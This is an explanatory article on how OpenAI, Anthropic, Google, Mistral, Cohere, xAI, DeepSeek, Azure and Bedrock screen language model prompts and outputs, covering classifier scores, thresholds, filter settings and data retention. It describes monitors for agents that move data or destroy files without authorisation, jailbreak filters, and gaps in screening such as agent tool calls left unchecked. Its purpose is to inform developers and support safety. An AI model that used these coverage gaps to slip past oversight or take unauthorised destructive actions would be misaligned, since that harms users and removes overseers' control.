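# Content moderation of prompts and responses in commercial language model services

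## How prompts and responses are screened

A language model is a program that answers text with text. The providers that run the largest models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to them through an API, an interface that lets one piece of software send requests to another. Usually, a developer pays for access and builds an application on the model, such as a homework tutor or a customer service chat. The end user types into that application, often without knowing whose model is answering. Content moderation here means checking what goes to the model (the prompt) and what comes back (the response) for material that the provider or the developer does not want.

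Providers set rules on what customers may do with their models in a usage policy. People could not enforce these rules by reading all the traffic. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a volume of trillions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, therefore do most of the screening, and people review selected cases later.

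### The path of a request

Suppose a student asks a homework tutor how the explosive in a First World War artillery shell worked. The question goes first to the developer's server, where the developer can check it before passing it on. The provider may then run it through another filter. If the question gets through, the model starts to write a response, which may itself be a refusal. Further classifiers may check the output as the model writes and cut it off. The response then returns to the developer's server, where the developer can check it before the student sees it. Afterwards, the provider may review the whole account's traffic for patterns.

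| Check | Who runs it | Can it stop a response? | Does the developer see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation endpoint | The developer calls it; the provider hosts it | Only if the developer's code acts on the scores | Yes, as scores and a yes-or-no flag |
| Content filter | The provider; some let the developer set the strictness | Yes | Yes, as an error or a stop code |
| The model's own refusal | The provider, through training | Yes, by answering with a refusal | Only as ordinary text |
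| Real-time blocking | The provider | Yes, before or during the response | Usually, as an error or a stop code |
| Abuse monitoring | The provider | Rarely the response under review, but it can lead to limits on later ones | Often only when a warning or restriction arrives |

A moderation endpoint is a separate API call that scores text or images for categories of harmful content but does not block anything. OpenAI offers one for free. As of November 2026, a developer can send it content alone or request scores alongside a generated response. In the second case, the model responds as usual, and the developer receives one result for the prompt and one for the output. Many applications stream responses, showing the text piece by piece as the model produces it. The output scores arrive only after the full text exists, so a developer who wants to screen the output before users see it has to hold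 the text back. The endpoint is optional, though OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends it and mentions the developer's own filter as an alternative. One such filter is a guard model, a language model trained to label content as allowed or not, which the developer can run directly.

A content filter is a classifier that runs as part of the service, without a separate call. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes one that checks both prompts and responses for the OpenAI models Microsoft sells through its Azure cloud. A blocked prompt produces an HTTP 400 error, the web's standard code for a bad request. A blocked response usually comes back empty, or stops partway if the application streams, and gives "content_filter" as the reason for stopping. If the filter is down or too slow, the request completes unfiltered, which a developer could easily miss because the only sign is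 an error message in a secondary field of an otherwise successful reply. According to Google's *Safety settings*, as of October 2026, the adjustable filters for its Gemini models are off by default, but the protections against content that endangers children always apply.

Providers train their models to refuse certain requests. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes the model's own refusal from the two other ways a request to the company's models can fail. Input that fails a validation check returns a 400 error, and a classifier's intervention returns a response with the stop reason "refusal". The model's own refusal returns standard text, which looks like any other answer to the developer's software, so a developer who counts refusals by their codes will miss these.

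Real-time blocking uses classifiers to stop a response before or while it reaches the user. The technology overlaps with that of content filters and differs mainly in what it targets. Microsoft's filter covers broad categories such as hate and violence, while the blocking system described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concentrates on biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks. A fast classifier first picks out conversations on those topics and passes them to a slower "safety reasoner", a model trained to classify responses by type of threat and block those that pose a high risk. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds classifiers that read the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs. If these classifiers detect signs that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the stream while a separate check determines whether to resume.

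Developers see different signs of screening depending on the provider and the intervention. Under the checks that OpenAI documented as of November 2026, a suspicious request may only seem slow, and a request that fails the check produces no text. When Anthropic blocks a request, it returns HTTP 200, the code for success, with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber", so an alarm that watches only error rates will not detect the refusal. Anthropic can also stop a response partway through, and its *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard the partial output. As a gentler intervention, when a classifier flags a suspected attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the system prompt, the standing directions that the model receives before the user's message. A developer would probably have trouble telling the resulting answer from an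 ordinary one.

Abuse monitoring is the provider's analysis of traffic over time. Microsoft separates it from filtering, which happens while the service processes a prompt. Microsoft monitors for recurring content or behaviour that suggests misuse, and may select a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for review. AI models review the sample by default, and people do so where necessary. Checks on single messages cannot replace this monitoring, because a user can build a harmful project out of steps that are each permissible, spread over several sessions or accounts. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries together for signs that the account as a whole is being misused.

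Developers mostly learn of abuse monitoring through its consequences, which range from a warning email to a ban. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can temporarily limit access to certain models while it reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI also runs a separate monitor that checks the model's own behaviour for agents moving data or destroying things without authorisation. Developers can retrieve the resulting alerts through the API.

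### From text to score to decision

*New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced OpenAI's moderation endpoint on 10 August 2022 as a free service for detecting text that was sexual, hateful or violent or that promoted self-harm. At first it covered only content from OpenAI's own API. The accompanying paper, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), is largely about finding enough undesired examples to train on. Only 3.4% of randomly sampled real traffic deserved any undesired label. So the team had an early version of the classifier score 500,000 samples and gave human labellers about 2,000 of them, favouring those with high scores and those on which the classifier was least certain. About 40% of these were undesired. Only about 5% of the training data was in languages other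 than English, a weakness that the next major version addressed. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) introduced that version on 26 September 2024. The new version used GPT-4o, accepted images as well as text, added two categories for advice on wrongdoing, and did better than its predecessor in 98% of the 40 languages tested. Twenty months later, OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still described the same model.

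For the 2022 design, Markov and colleagues took a small GPT model, which predicts the next word, and replaced its last layer with eight small networks, one for each category of content. The remaining layers turn the text into a long list of numbers that represents it, and each small network reduces that list to a single score. Training on labelled examples pushes the score towards 1 for texts that fit the category and towards 0 for texts that do not. Because the eight networks work independently, a racist threat can score high for both hate and violence. The current endpoint returns thirteen such scores, each between 0 and 1.

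A score of this sort measures confidence that the text belongs in the category, not how severe the text is. In Google's example, a classifier may give "The robot punched me" a higher score for unsafe content than "The robot slashed me up", although most people would call the slashing worse. Google's cloud platform computes a separate severity score for this reason, and Microsoft's filter sorts content into severity levels.

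To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which content is flagged. Google's *Safety and content filters* gives an example in which a developer instructs a Gemini model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe in the dark. The filter gives the response a harassment score of 0.716, which Google's system converts to "medium". The developer has chosen to block everything rated "low" or higher, so the filter blocks the response. If the developer had chosen to block only "high", the response would have gone through.

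OpenAI's endpoint has preset thresholds, and its "flagged" field shows whether the content exceeded them but not what they are. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one participant asked the company to publish the thresholds, since developers otherwise have to guess them. Developers can also ignore the field and set their own threshold for each category, such as a strict one for sexual content about minors and a loose one for violence in a game.

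The quality of a threshold depends on the errors it produces, which three measures describe. For example, if 4 of 100 messages violate the rules, roughly the proportion that Markov and colleagues found in random traffic, a classifier might flag 9 of the 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Violating (4) | 3 | 1 |
| Harmless (96) | 6 | 90 |

Suppose a classifier screens 100 messages, 4 of which violate the rules, and flags 3 of those 4 along with 6 of the 96 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of violating messages it flags, is 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it flags, is about 6%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that violate the rules, is 3 of 9, or 33%, so two-thirds of its flags are mistaken despite the low false positive rate.

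Precision is low because violations are rare. If 50 of the 100 messages broke the rules, the same classifier, with the same recall and false positive rate, would have a precision above 90%. Precision falls much further when violations are rarer. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled, or 4 in 10,000. At the rates above, a classifier would catch 3 of those 4 and also flag about 625 harmless messages. Accuracy, the share of all messages that the classifier gets right, hides this problem. It is 93% in the example, but a classifier that never flagged anything would reach 96%. Markov and colleagues rejected accuracy for the same reason when they audited their human labellers' work.

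Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate. A developer can measure this trade-off for a given application only by testing on messages like the ones its users send.

### Flags, rules and harm

Even a perfectly tuned classifier can only determine whether a text fits a category. Whether the text breaks a usage policy depends on the wording of the rules and on context, and whether it would help someone do serious harm depends on what it would let them do that they could not do before. People often assume that a flagged text meets all three conditions.

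The student's question about artillery shells could count as violence in Microsoft's scheme, which includes language that describes weapons, even though it is reasonable for a history essay and a general answer would not help anyone build a weapon. Markov and colleagues give the example of "I will kill you", which their labelling rules count as violence but which may be acceptable in a novel. A model's refusal can also trigger the moderation endpoint, because a sentence that declines to explain how to build a weapon still mentions weapons. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. Similarly, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states, as of July 2026, that a notice of an extra check on a request does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

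Content can also break a provider's rules without being dangerous in the ordinary sense. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict using its models to help develop competing ones, and its classifiers have a category for such requests, "frontier_llm", which legitimate machine learning work can trigger. None of the thirteen categories on OpenAI's moderation endpoint covers these requests, so a developer who screened prompts there would not be warned that Anthropic might refuse them.

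Serious harm is hardest for a developer to detect when nothing is flagged. For example, a request for help with a failing respiratory virus experiment contains nothing abusive and usually comes from someone with a good reason to ask. OpenAI still restricts some help of this type because it is dual-use, meaning the same advice can serve vaccine research or help someone make a weapon. A classifier that scores only the wording will give both requests the same score if they are worded identically.

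## What model makers screen on their own APIs

The screening applied to a homework-tutoring app depends heavily on whose API its developer chose. On Google's Gemini API, the adjustable filters for harassment and hate speech are off unless the developer turns them on. OpenAI checks for signs of dangerous biology and chemistry whether or not the developer wants it to, but relies mostly on the model's training and the developer to handle insults and threats. Under DeepSeek's terms, the developer must monitor for misuse, but the terms mention no tool for doing so.

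These arrangements apply to customers who buy directly from the model's maker. Cloud platforms that sell the same models can run their own filters. Most providers revise their documentation often and don't date it, so each month given here is a month when the documentation matched the description.

### OpenAI

OpenAI does not require developers to use its moderation endpoint. As of September 2026, its safety guide only advises them to use the endpoint or a filter of their own. OpenAI still expects traffic from applications that use neither to comply with its usage policies.

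Replies on OpenAI's forum disagree in the thread *Is the moderation API required?* One person answered no but advised using it anyway, because if several users send unacceptable content and the developer has no filter, OpenAI may conclude that the developer is not trying and impose harsher sanctions. Another answered yes, unless the developer builds a filter, because the application has to comply with the usage policies. Someone later compared the endpoint to a motorcycle helmet in Minnesota, where adults may legally ride without one but need it if they crash.

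The answers conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI requires developers to comply with its usage policies but lets them choose how to filter content. An application with many users will probably need some filter to comply. The prediction about harsher sanctions is a forum participant's guess. As of November 2026, OpenAI recommends safety identifiers in its advice on avoiding bans. These are hashed labels for individual end users that the developer sends with each request, so that OpenAI can block one user instead of the whole organisation. They are also optional, and OpenAI does not mention the moderation endpoint in that advice.

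OpenAI comes closest to requiring a filter when an application, such as a homework tutor, serves minors. As of April 2026, its *Under 18 API Guidance* requires developers of such applications to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and suitable for the users' age. It suggests content filters, monitoring and age checks. OpenAI may audit developers and suspend those who repeatedly fail to show that they comply. It does not prescribe a particular filter, so developers could presumably use a guard model instead of the endpoint.

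As of November 2026, OpenAI's moderation endpoint accepts text and images but not audio. Seven of its thirteen categories, including hate, harassment and sexual content about minors, work only on text. If a developer sends an image alone, OpenAI returns a score of 0 for those seven, which is easy to mistake for a clean result. OpenAI tells developers not to send suspected child sexual abuse material to the endpoint and offers approved organisations a separate image classifier for such material.

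The endpoint also does little to keep a developer out of trouble with OpenAI unless the developer calls it before sending a prompt to the model and holds back any prompt it flags. In the forum thread *New feature*, a developer made this point about the option to request scores together with a generated response. The model still runs the flagged prompt, so OpenAI sees the request even if the developer uses the scores to withhold the answer. A prompt with a low score may still cause trouble, because none of the thirteen categories is specific to biology or cybersecurity, where OpenAI's own checks are most active.

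OpenAI runs some checks on API requests regardless of what the developer does. In one check, introduced with GPT-5, it classifies requests by risk and may restrict users or organisations whose activity in biology or chemistry looks suspicious. OpenAI's description still refers to GPT-5, but the sample code calls a GPT-6.1 model, so the check probably covers later models too. OpenAI separately monitors for suspicious cybersecurity activity on models it rates High or Critical in that area, which as of November 2026 include GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. It also scans image and file inputs for child sexual abuse material.

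The reach of OpenAI's monitor for agents that move data or destroy things without authorisation depends on which interface the developer uses. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* sets out the differences, as of September 2026:

- On the Responses API, OpenAI monitors requests to the models that the system covers. It can stop a conversation automatically only if the developer uses one of three specified ways of carrying context from one request to the next.
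- On the Responses API without any of those three, OpenAI can send the developer an alert but does not stop the conversation.
- On the Chat Completions API, this monitor does not run at all, though other checks do.

A developer could therefore lose this protection by choosing Chat Completions for unrelated reasons. Even on the Responses API, the monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so the agent may delete files before the monitor flags a problem.

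#### Screening without stored data

As of November 2026, OpenAI logs API use by default to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results. OpenAI retains no abuse monitoring data from its moderation endpoint.

OpenAI does not store the prompts and responses of customers approved for zero data retention. A second option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, keeps customer content out of the monitoring logs but still allows features that need to store data. Neither option turns off the automated checks. As an added cybersecurity measure for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI can reject individual suspicious requests with an error, as well as limit access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. This is perhaps because it has less history for judging these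 accounts.

Misuse spread over many requests is harder to spot when the provider keeps no records of them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, acknowledges that the checks then in use for zero-retention customers looked at each interaction separately. It previews Private Safety Processing as a remedy. The customer keeps the content on its own infrastructure, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of any alert. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer has. By November, OpenAI's documentation listed the system as an option for customers who set up the necessary storage.

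Even under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, and people review them. OpenAI can also notify a customer in writing that particular models are ineligible for zero data retention. It may then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that staff do not read unless the law requires it. It may instead keep the content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it, if it needs to do so to investigate or prevent severe risks. A customer that has promised its clients that nobody at OpenAI will see their data should check which of these terms apply.

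Developers can decide what to do with moderation scores, but they cannot adjust OpenAI's own checks. OpenAI can loosen some of these checks for vetted users with a legitimate need through its trusted access programme. Approval for its cybersecurity programme covers only a specified person or service, project and model, and does not include zero data retention. Developers without such approval can contact support if OpenAI repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless request. As of July 2026, OpenAI asks them for the exact message, the model, the time and the request ID, so developers who do not log these will have a weaker case.

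### Anthropic

Anthropic puts more of its screening inside the service and offers developers fewer controls over it. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety*, as of June 2026, describes three features. Detection models flag content that may violate the usage policy. Safety filters on prompts may block a response when those models flag content. Enhanced safety filters make the detection models more sensitive. Anthropic may apply these enhanced filters temporarily to users who repeatedly break the rules, then remove them after a period with few or no violations, so the same prompt could go through for one user and not for another. Anthropic warns that all three can produce false positives and false negatives. It does not specify which cover API traffic and which cover only its own chat products.

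According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the company has run classifiers on its API since Claude 4 that can stop a response while it streams. By autumn 2026, Anthropic listed six models with safety classifiers that can decline a request: Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5, Opus 5.5, Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. These classifiers come with the models, and Anthropic documents no setting that turns them off or changes their thresholds.

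A developer can send a refused request to a different Claude model, and Anthropic says that this usually produces an answer. Anthropic's own applications switch from a Fable model automatically. On the API, as of November 2026, the application receives only the refusal unless the developer sets up a fallback. The developer can have the API retry the request, for example by naming Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5. Because Anthropic openly supports this, a refusal from a Fable classifier often means that Anthropic does not want that particular model to answer, not that it prohibits the request. In a homework tutor, a fallback would give students a slightly weaker answer in many cases where the classifier blocks a request by mistake.

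Anthropic's guides differ on how a model's own refusals appear in the API. The streaming guide describes them as ordinary text. The billing guide for Fable 5 states that they carry the same "refusal" stop reason as a classifier's block, and that the category field identifies the classifier. The difference may reflect a change between models. Either way, a developer who wants to count classifier blocks should record both the category and the stop reason.

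As of June 2026, Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* lists measures for developers who want more screening than this, ordered from basic to ambitious. At the basic level, developers store an ID with every API call, require customers to sign up, explain what uses are allowed, and warn or suspend customers who repeatedly break the rules. They may also pass hashed user IDs to Anthropic so that it can trace violations more precisely. At the next level, they can limit users to a fixed set of prompts or to questions about the developer's own documents. They can also write to Anthropic to request additional safety filters, a free tool that detects potentially harmful prompts in real time. The most ambitious measure is a team of people who review prompts that Claude or a moderation API has marked as harmful.

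Anthropic presents all of these as suggestions, but it requires developers to comply with its terms and usage policy and may suspend or terminate their access if they don't. The basic measures might be enough for an internal tool with twenty known users, but tracing a violation with them would be much harder on an anonymous public chatbot.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ most visibly over stored data. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reported that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A hospital or bank that could not accept this would have had to use another model.

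### Google's Gemini API

Google gives developers the most direct control over blocking. As of October 2026, Google lists five adjustable categories for the Gemini API: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety filters. The developer can set each category to one of four levels:

| Setting | What the filter blocks |
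|---|---|
| Off | Nothing |
| Block few | Content with a high probability of being unsafe |
| Block some | Content with a medium or high probability |
| Block most | Content with a low, medium or high probability |

For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filter for every category, including jailbreaks, is off unless the developer sets it. Google's reason is that the models are safe enough for most uses without filters. But Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, written for users of its Firebase app toolkit and also current in October 2026, warns that Gemini models can still produce harmful responses, especially when a prompt explicitly asks for them. Developers whose users are strangers or children have good reason not to rely on the default.

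The Firebase documentation lists a slightly different set of controls. It leaves out the jailbreak category and adds one for civic integrity, meaning content that might mislead voters, though this category works only with some models and in some regions. It also lists two settings that block nothing, "BLOCK_NONE" and "OFF". Google returns content ratings only with "BLOCK_NONE", so developers who choose it can apply their own rules. The documentation for Google's Interactions API lists only "OFF", so developers using that API may need a separate moderation tool if they want ratings without blocking.

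Google has built-in protections that no setting affects. According to its Firebase documentation, they apply to all prompts and responses and cover cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as well as child safety. The documentation also describes fixed filters for prohibited content, such as child sexual abuse material, and for responses that might expose sensitive personal data, such as national ID or financial account numbers. The personal data filter could block a legitimate response, such as a bank's assistant reading an account number back to its owner, and loosening the other filters would not help.

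When the Interactions API blocks a request, it returns an HTTP 400 error with a code for the reason ("safety", "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" or "blocklist"). A developer who gets "jailbreak" can consider a looser setting for that category, but one who gets "prohibited_content" probably has to change the application.

Google also monitors for abuse separately from the filters. Under Google's *Additional usage policies*, as of May 2026, automated systems scan API use for violations such as hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, the same four subjects that the main adjustable filters cover. Google keeps prompts, context and responses for 55 days for this purpose, and authorised employees may review flagged content. The usage policy still applies when a developer turns off a filter. If a developer turns off the harassment filter so that the villain in a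 video game can insult the player, the insults will get through, but Google may still notice them and email to ask what the application is for.

### Mistral, Cohere, xAI and DeepSeek

Mistral, a French company, provides screening tools and lets developers decide whether to use them. Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, as of August 2026, describes two. The first is a moderation API that scores text in eleven categories. The second, which Mistral recommends, is "custom guardrails" that the developer includes in the request. If the developer sets a threshold of 0.1 for sexual content and a prompt scores 0.3, Mistral rejects the prompt with a 403 error before it reaches the model. The guardrails check only the input, so a developer who wants to screen the model's answers has to send them to the moderation API separately.

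Mistral's categories cover a broader range of content that a business might want to avoid. Along with hate and violence, they include detailed medical, financial and legal advice, which is often harmless and sometimes an application's whole purpose. A pharmacy's chatbot would probably trigger the health category constantly, so its developer would want to disable that category by setting its threshold to 1. Developers can also set Mistral to reject any request it could not check because the moderation service failed. Microsoft's Azure filter, by contrast, lets requests through unfiltered when it is down.

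The moderation model behind both tools dates from March 2026, and Mistral (2026) lists it as free. Mistral is phasing out an older option, described in its *Safe Prompt*, that adds safety instructions to the prompt. In August 2026, the company also released Shieldstral, a guard model that developers can download and run themselves. According to Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation*, a developer writes a policy as a yes-or-no question and gets back a score, without retraining the model. Mistral's moderation guide documents no screening that runs by default.

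Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, takes the approach that Mistral is abandoning. Cohere's *Safety Modes*, as of November 2026, describes settings that give the model instructions. Contextual mode, the default, allows the model to discuss violence, hate or sex but not to provide anything that could lead to harm. Strict mode tells it to reject those subjects altogether. Cohere's example is a request to explain in gory detail how people died of the plague. The model starts to explain the disease in contextual mode but apologises and declines in strict mode, which would not help a student writing a history essay.

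Because a mode is an instruction to the model and not a separate classifier, it works only as well as the model follows it, and the refusal in Cohere's example arrives as ordinary text. If a request gives the model tools or documents, Cohere uses contextual mode even if the developer asked for strict. Strict mode, which Cohere recommends for enterprise use, is therefore unavailable to a company assistant that answers questions from internal documents. Developers could once turn the modes off, but they cannot on Command R7B, released in late 2024, or on newer models. Separately, Cohere states that most of its Command models have built-in protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, and that nobody can adjust these protections. It does not explain how they work.

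xAI, the maker of the Grok models, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in effect since 14 August, applies to developers as well as consumers. It forbids jailbreaking and bars customers from getting around safeguards unless they have written consent or belong to an official red team, a group that tests the system by attacking it. The policy describes no moderation endpoint, filter or setting. It does state that the company reports suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a US clearing house for such reports. The company must therefore learn of some of this material, but it could do so by scanning traffic or through complaints from users.

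The Chinese company DeepSeek documents even less. DeepSeek's *Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), in effect since 29 April, describes its API as a neutral, basic technology service and makes developers responsible for managing what their end users do. Developers must set up measures including monitoring, warnings and emergency responses. The terms offer no tool for this and describe no filter that DeepSeek runs. But DeepSeek can restrict or close an account without notice if it believes that the developer or an end user may have broken the terms, so it presumably has some way of detecting violations. A developer who builds a homework tutor on DeepSeek's API should plan to supply all of the screening and be prepared for DeepSeek to object to content that the developer's own filter allowed.

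### The arrangements compared

"None documented" in this table means that the policy or guide discussed above describes no such screening or tool.

| Provider | Always screened | Tool offered | Tool required? | Adjustable by whom | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical risk; cybersecurity on models rated High or Critical; images and files for child sexual abuse material | Free moderation endpoint | No, but developers serving minors must take reasonable steps | Developer, for the use of scores; OpenAI, for its own checks and data retention | April to November 2026 |
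| Anthropic | Potential policy violations, by classifiers on recent models | Additional safety filters, free on request | No | Anthropic; the developer can set a fallback model | June to November 2026 |
| Google | Severe harms, prohibited content and some personal data; abuse monitoring of API use | Adjustable filters, off by default | No | Developer, for the adjustable filters only | May to October 2026 |
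| Mistral | None documented | Moderation API, custom guardrails and a downloadable guard model | No | Developer | March to August 2026 |
| Cohere | Core harms, such as content that endangers children | Safety modes | Yes on newer models, which always run in one of the two modes | Developer, between two modes, unless the request includes tools or documents | November 2026 |
| xAI | None documented | None documented | No tool to require | None documented | August 2026 |
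| DeepSeek | None documented | None documented | No tool to require, but developers must monitor use | None documented | April 2026 |

The table covers only screening that providers disclose. Mistral, xAI and DeepSeek may run filters that they do not describe, and the other four may run more than they list. Developers can only partly check this by testing. If a model declines to answer, the developer often cannot tell whether a hidden filter caused the refusal or the model was trained to refuse. Even if the model answers, a classifier may have flagged the request for later review. Some documented interventions, such as Anthropic's additions to the system prompt, also leave no visible trace. A developer who needs a definite answer, such as for an audit, will have to get it from the provider in writing.

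## What cloud platforms and model hosts screen

Many developers buy a language model from a cloud platform rather than from its maker, often because their company already runs its other software there. A developer can get an OpenAI model from OpenAI, from Microsoft's Azure cloud or from Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Amazon says customers can call GPT-6 Astra through Bedrock. But a cloud platform may add its own content filter, and the maker may never see the traffic. The choice of seller can therefore determine whether the homework tutor answers a history question.

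### Microsoft Azure

Microsoft sells models through Foundry, the part of Azure for building AI applications. Its content filter runs by default on the text models that Azure itself sells. Microsoft now calls the filter "Guardrails", though some of its pages still use the old name. Amazon also uses the word "Guardrails", but for an optional product.

As of June 2026, Microsoft screens for four categories of harm: hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. The filter rates text in each category as safe, low, medium or high severity. By default, it blocks prompts and responses that it rates medium or high. Microsoft publishes an example for each level, paraphrased here for two of the categories:

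| Severity | Violence | Self-harm | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Thanking someone for a "blast" | Noting that binging and purging may be a warning sign | Allowed |
| Low | Claiming that physical punishment does children no harm | Asking for advice about one's own thoughts of self-harm | Allowed |
| Medium | Advising someone to kill a stranger in another city | Telling someone to kill themselves | Blocked |
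| High | Planning a bomb threat against a hospital | Praising suicide and suggesting a method | Blocked |

In an application that serves teenagers, the strictest self-harm setting would block a user who asks for advice about their own thoughts of self-harm, because the filter rates that message at the low level. Such messages are the ones that most need a good answer. The application would receive an error, and the teenager would see whatever the developer had prepared for that case, which might be nothing.

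The medium level for violence is also broad. It includes both instructions for hurting someone and references to the Holocaust, known mass shootings and terrorist groups, even when the writer does not endorse them. Any threshold that blocks the instructions therefore blocks the references too.

The default settings also check prompts for jailbreaks and responses for protected material, such as known song lyrics and code that matches public repositories. For image-generation models, they also check prompts for profanity, depictions of public figures and deceptive pictures of political candidates. Microsoft describes the jailbreak and protected-material checks on text models as optional, but a customer may need the code check to qualify for its Customer Copyright Commitment, which protects customers against copyright claims.

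Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers on eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. The filter works in many other languages, but Microsoft warns that its quality may vary. A developer whose students write in Polish or Arabic would need to test it in those languages.

#### What customers can change

Any customer can set the threshold for each harm category to low, medium or high, and can choose different levels for prompts and responses. Each threshold is named for the mildest content that the filter blocks, so "low" is the strictest setting and "high" is the loosest.

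As of June 2026, Microsoft's overview describes the "Low" setting as flagging content at low severity and above, but labels it "least restrictive". The label is probably backwards, since Microsoft's *Content filtering*, in a version from October 2024, calls blocking all three severity levels the strictest configuration. A developer who trusted the label and chose "High" to protect students would loosen the filter. Microsoft suggests sending a test prompt that should trigger the filter, which would reveal the mistake.

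Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filter off, even partially. As of June 2026, Microsoft accepts applications only from customers and partners managed by one of its account teams or enrolled in an eligible programme. The rule seems to have loosened slightly since December 2025, when Microsoft accepted applications only from managed customers and said it was not possible to become one.

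Azure can instead rate content without blocking it, so that developers can apply their own rules, as they can with OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Microsoft's *Content filtering in Azure AI Studio* calls this mode "annotate only". As of December 2025, using it for the four harm categories required the same approval.

Microsoft may reject a request to loosen its filter. On Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Q&A, a customer whose work regularly involved subjects the filter covers complained that it blocked a prompt even after they had removed everything that might have triggered it by mistake. According to a May 2026 reply in the thread, Microsoft had turned down an application for modified guardrails. One thread can't show how often this happens, but a developer who handles crime reports or abuse complaints has reason to test Azure's "High" setting before committing to the platform, because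 it may be the loosest one they can get.

Agents are applications in which the model can use tools such as search or email. As of June 2026, Foundry's guardrails for agents are in preview and cover only agents built with its own agent service. An agent without a guardrail inherits the one on its underlying model. If the developer assigns the agent a guardrail, it replaces the model's entirely. In one of Microsoft's examples, the agent's guardrail checks for violence in the user's prompt and the final answer, but not in what the agent sends to a tool or gets back. An agent set up this way could email someone a threat without the guardrail checking it.

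#### Abuse monitoring and the exemption from it

As of May 2026, Microsoft stores prompts and responses for human abuse review but not for automated abuse monitoring. It stores them in the part of the world where the customer's Azure resource is located.

The reviewers are authorised Microsoft employees who can open content only if the system has flagged it or it belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They work on secured computers and need a team manager's approval for access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. According to a July 2025 description by Microsoft, reviewers may confirm or correct the classifier's decision, so human review can also help a customer whose content was wrongly flagged.

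Managed customers that cannot let outsiders read their prompts, such as some hospitals and law firms, can apply to Microsoft for modified abuse monitoring, although the criteria may be stricter for some advanced models. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing the customer's content for human review, and its employees do not read it. Automated review of prompts and responses may continue as they pass through the service. If this review detects signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

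A customer can check whether the exemption is active. In the Azure portal, the resource's list of capabilities should include an entry called "ContentLogging" with the value "false". The entry appears only when storage is off, so if it is missing, Microsoft may still be storing content.

Microsoft does not make any of this content available to OpenAI. It hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment and does not connect them to OpenAI's services. OpenAI's checks on its own API traffic therefore don't protect Azure customers or lead to action against them.

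### Amazon Bedrock

AWS offers an optional screening product on Bedrock called Guardrails, which the developer configures and pays for. AWS also runs automated abuse detection, which the developer does not have to set up.

#### Guardrails

As of October 2026, a developer applies an Amazon Bedrock guardrail by referencing it in the request to the model, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. AWS's *Create your guardrail* lists six categories of harmful content: hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks. The developer can also block particular words or whole topics and mask personal information. A bank could use one guardrail to hide account numbers and stop its assistant from giving investment advice.

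Bedrock checks the prompt first. If the guardrail blocks it, the application receives a message the developer wrote in advance. Otherwise the model answers, and Bedrock checks the answer. It may replace the answer with the prepared message or mask the sensitive parts. The developer pays for generating an answer even if Bedrock blocks it, but pays only for the check if Bedrock blocks the prompt.

The content filters do not cover reasoning, the text that some models write before their final answer. An application that displays reasoning would show users text that the filters have not screened.

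Guardrails and Azure's filter use the same words for their settings, but with nearly opposite meanings. Azure's thresholds refer to the content's severity. As of August 2026, AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines filter strength by the classifier's confidence that content is harmful.

| Setting | What Azure blocks | What Bedrock Guardrails blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content of low, medium or high severity | Content classified as harmful with high confidence |
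| Medium | Content of medium or high severity | Content classified with medium or high confidence |
| High | Only content of high severity | Content classified with low, medium or high confidence |
| Off or None | Nothing, but the customer needs approval | Nothing |

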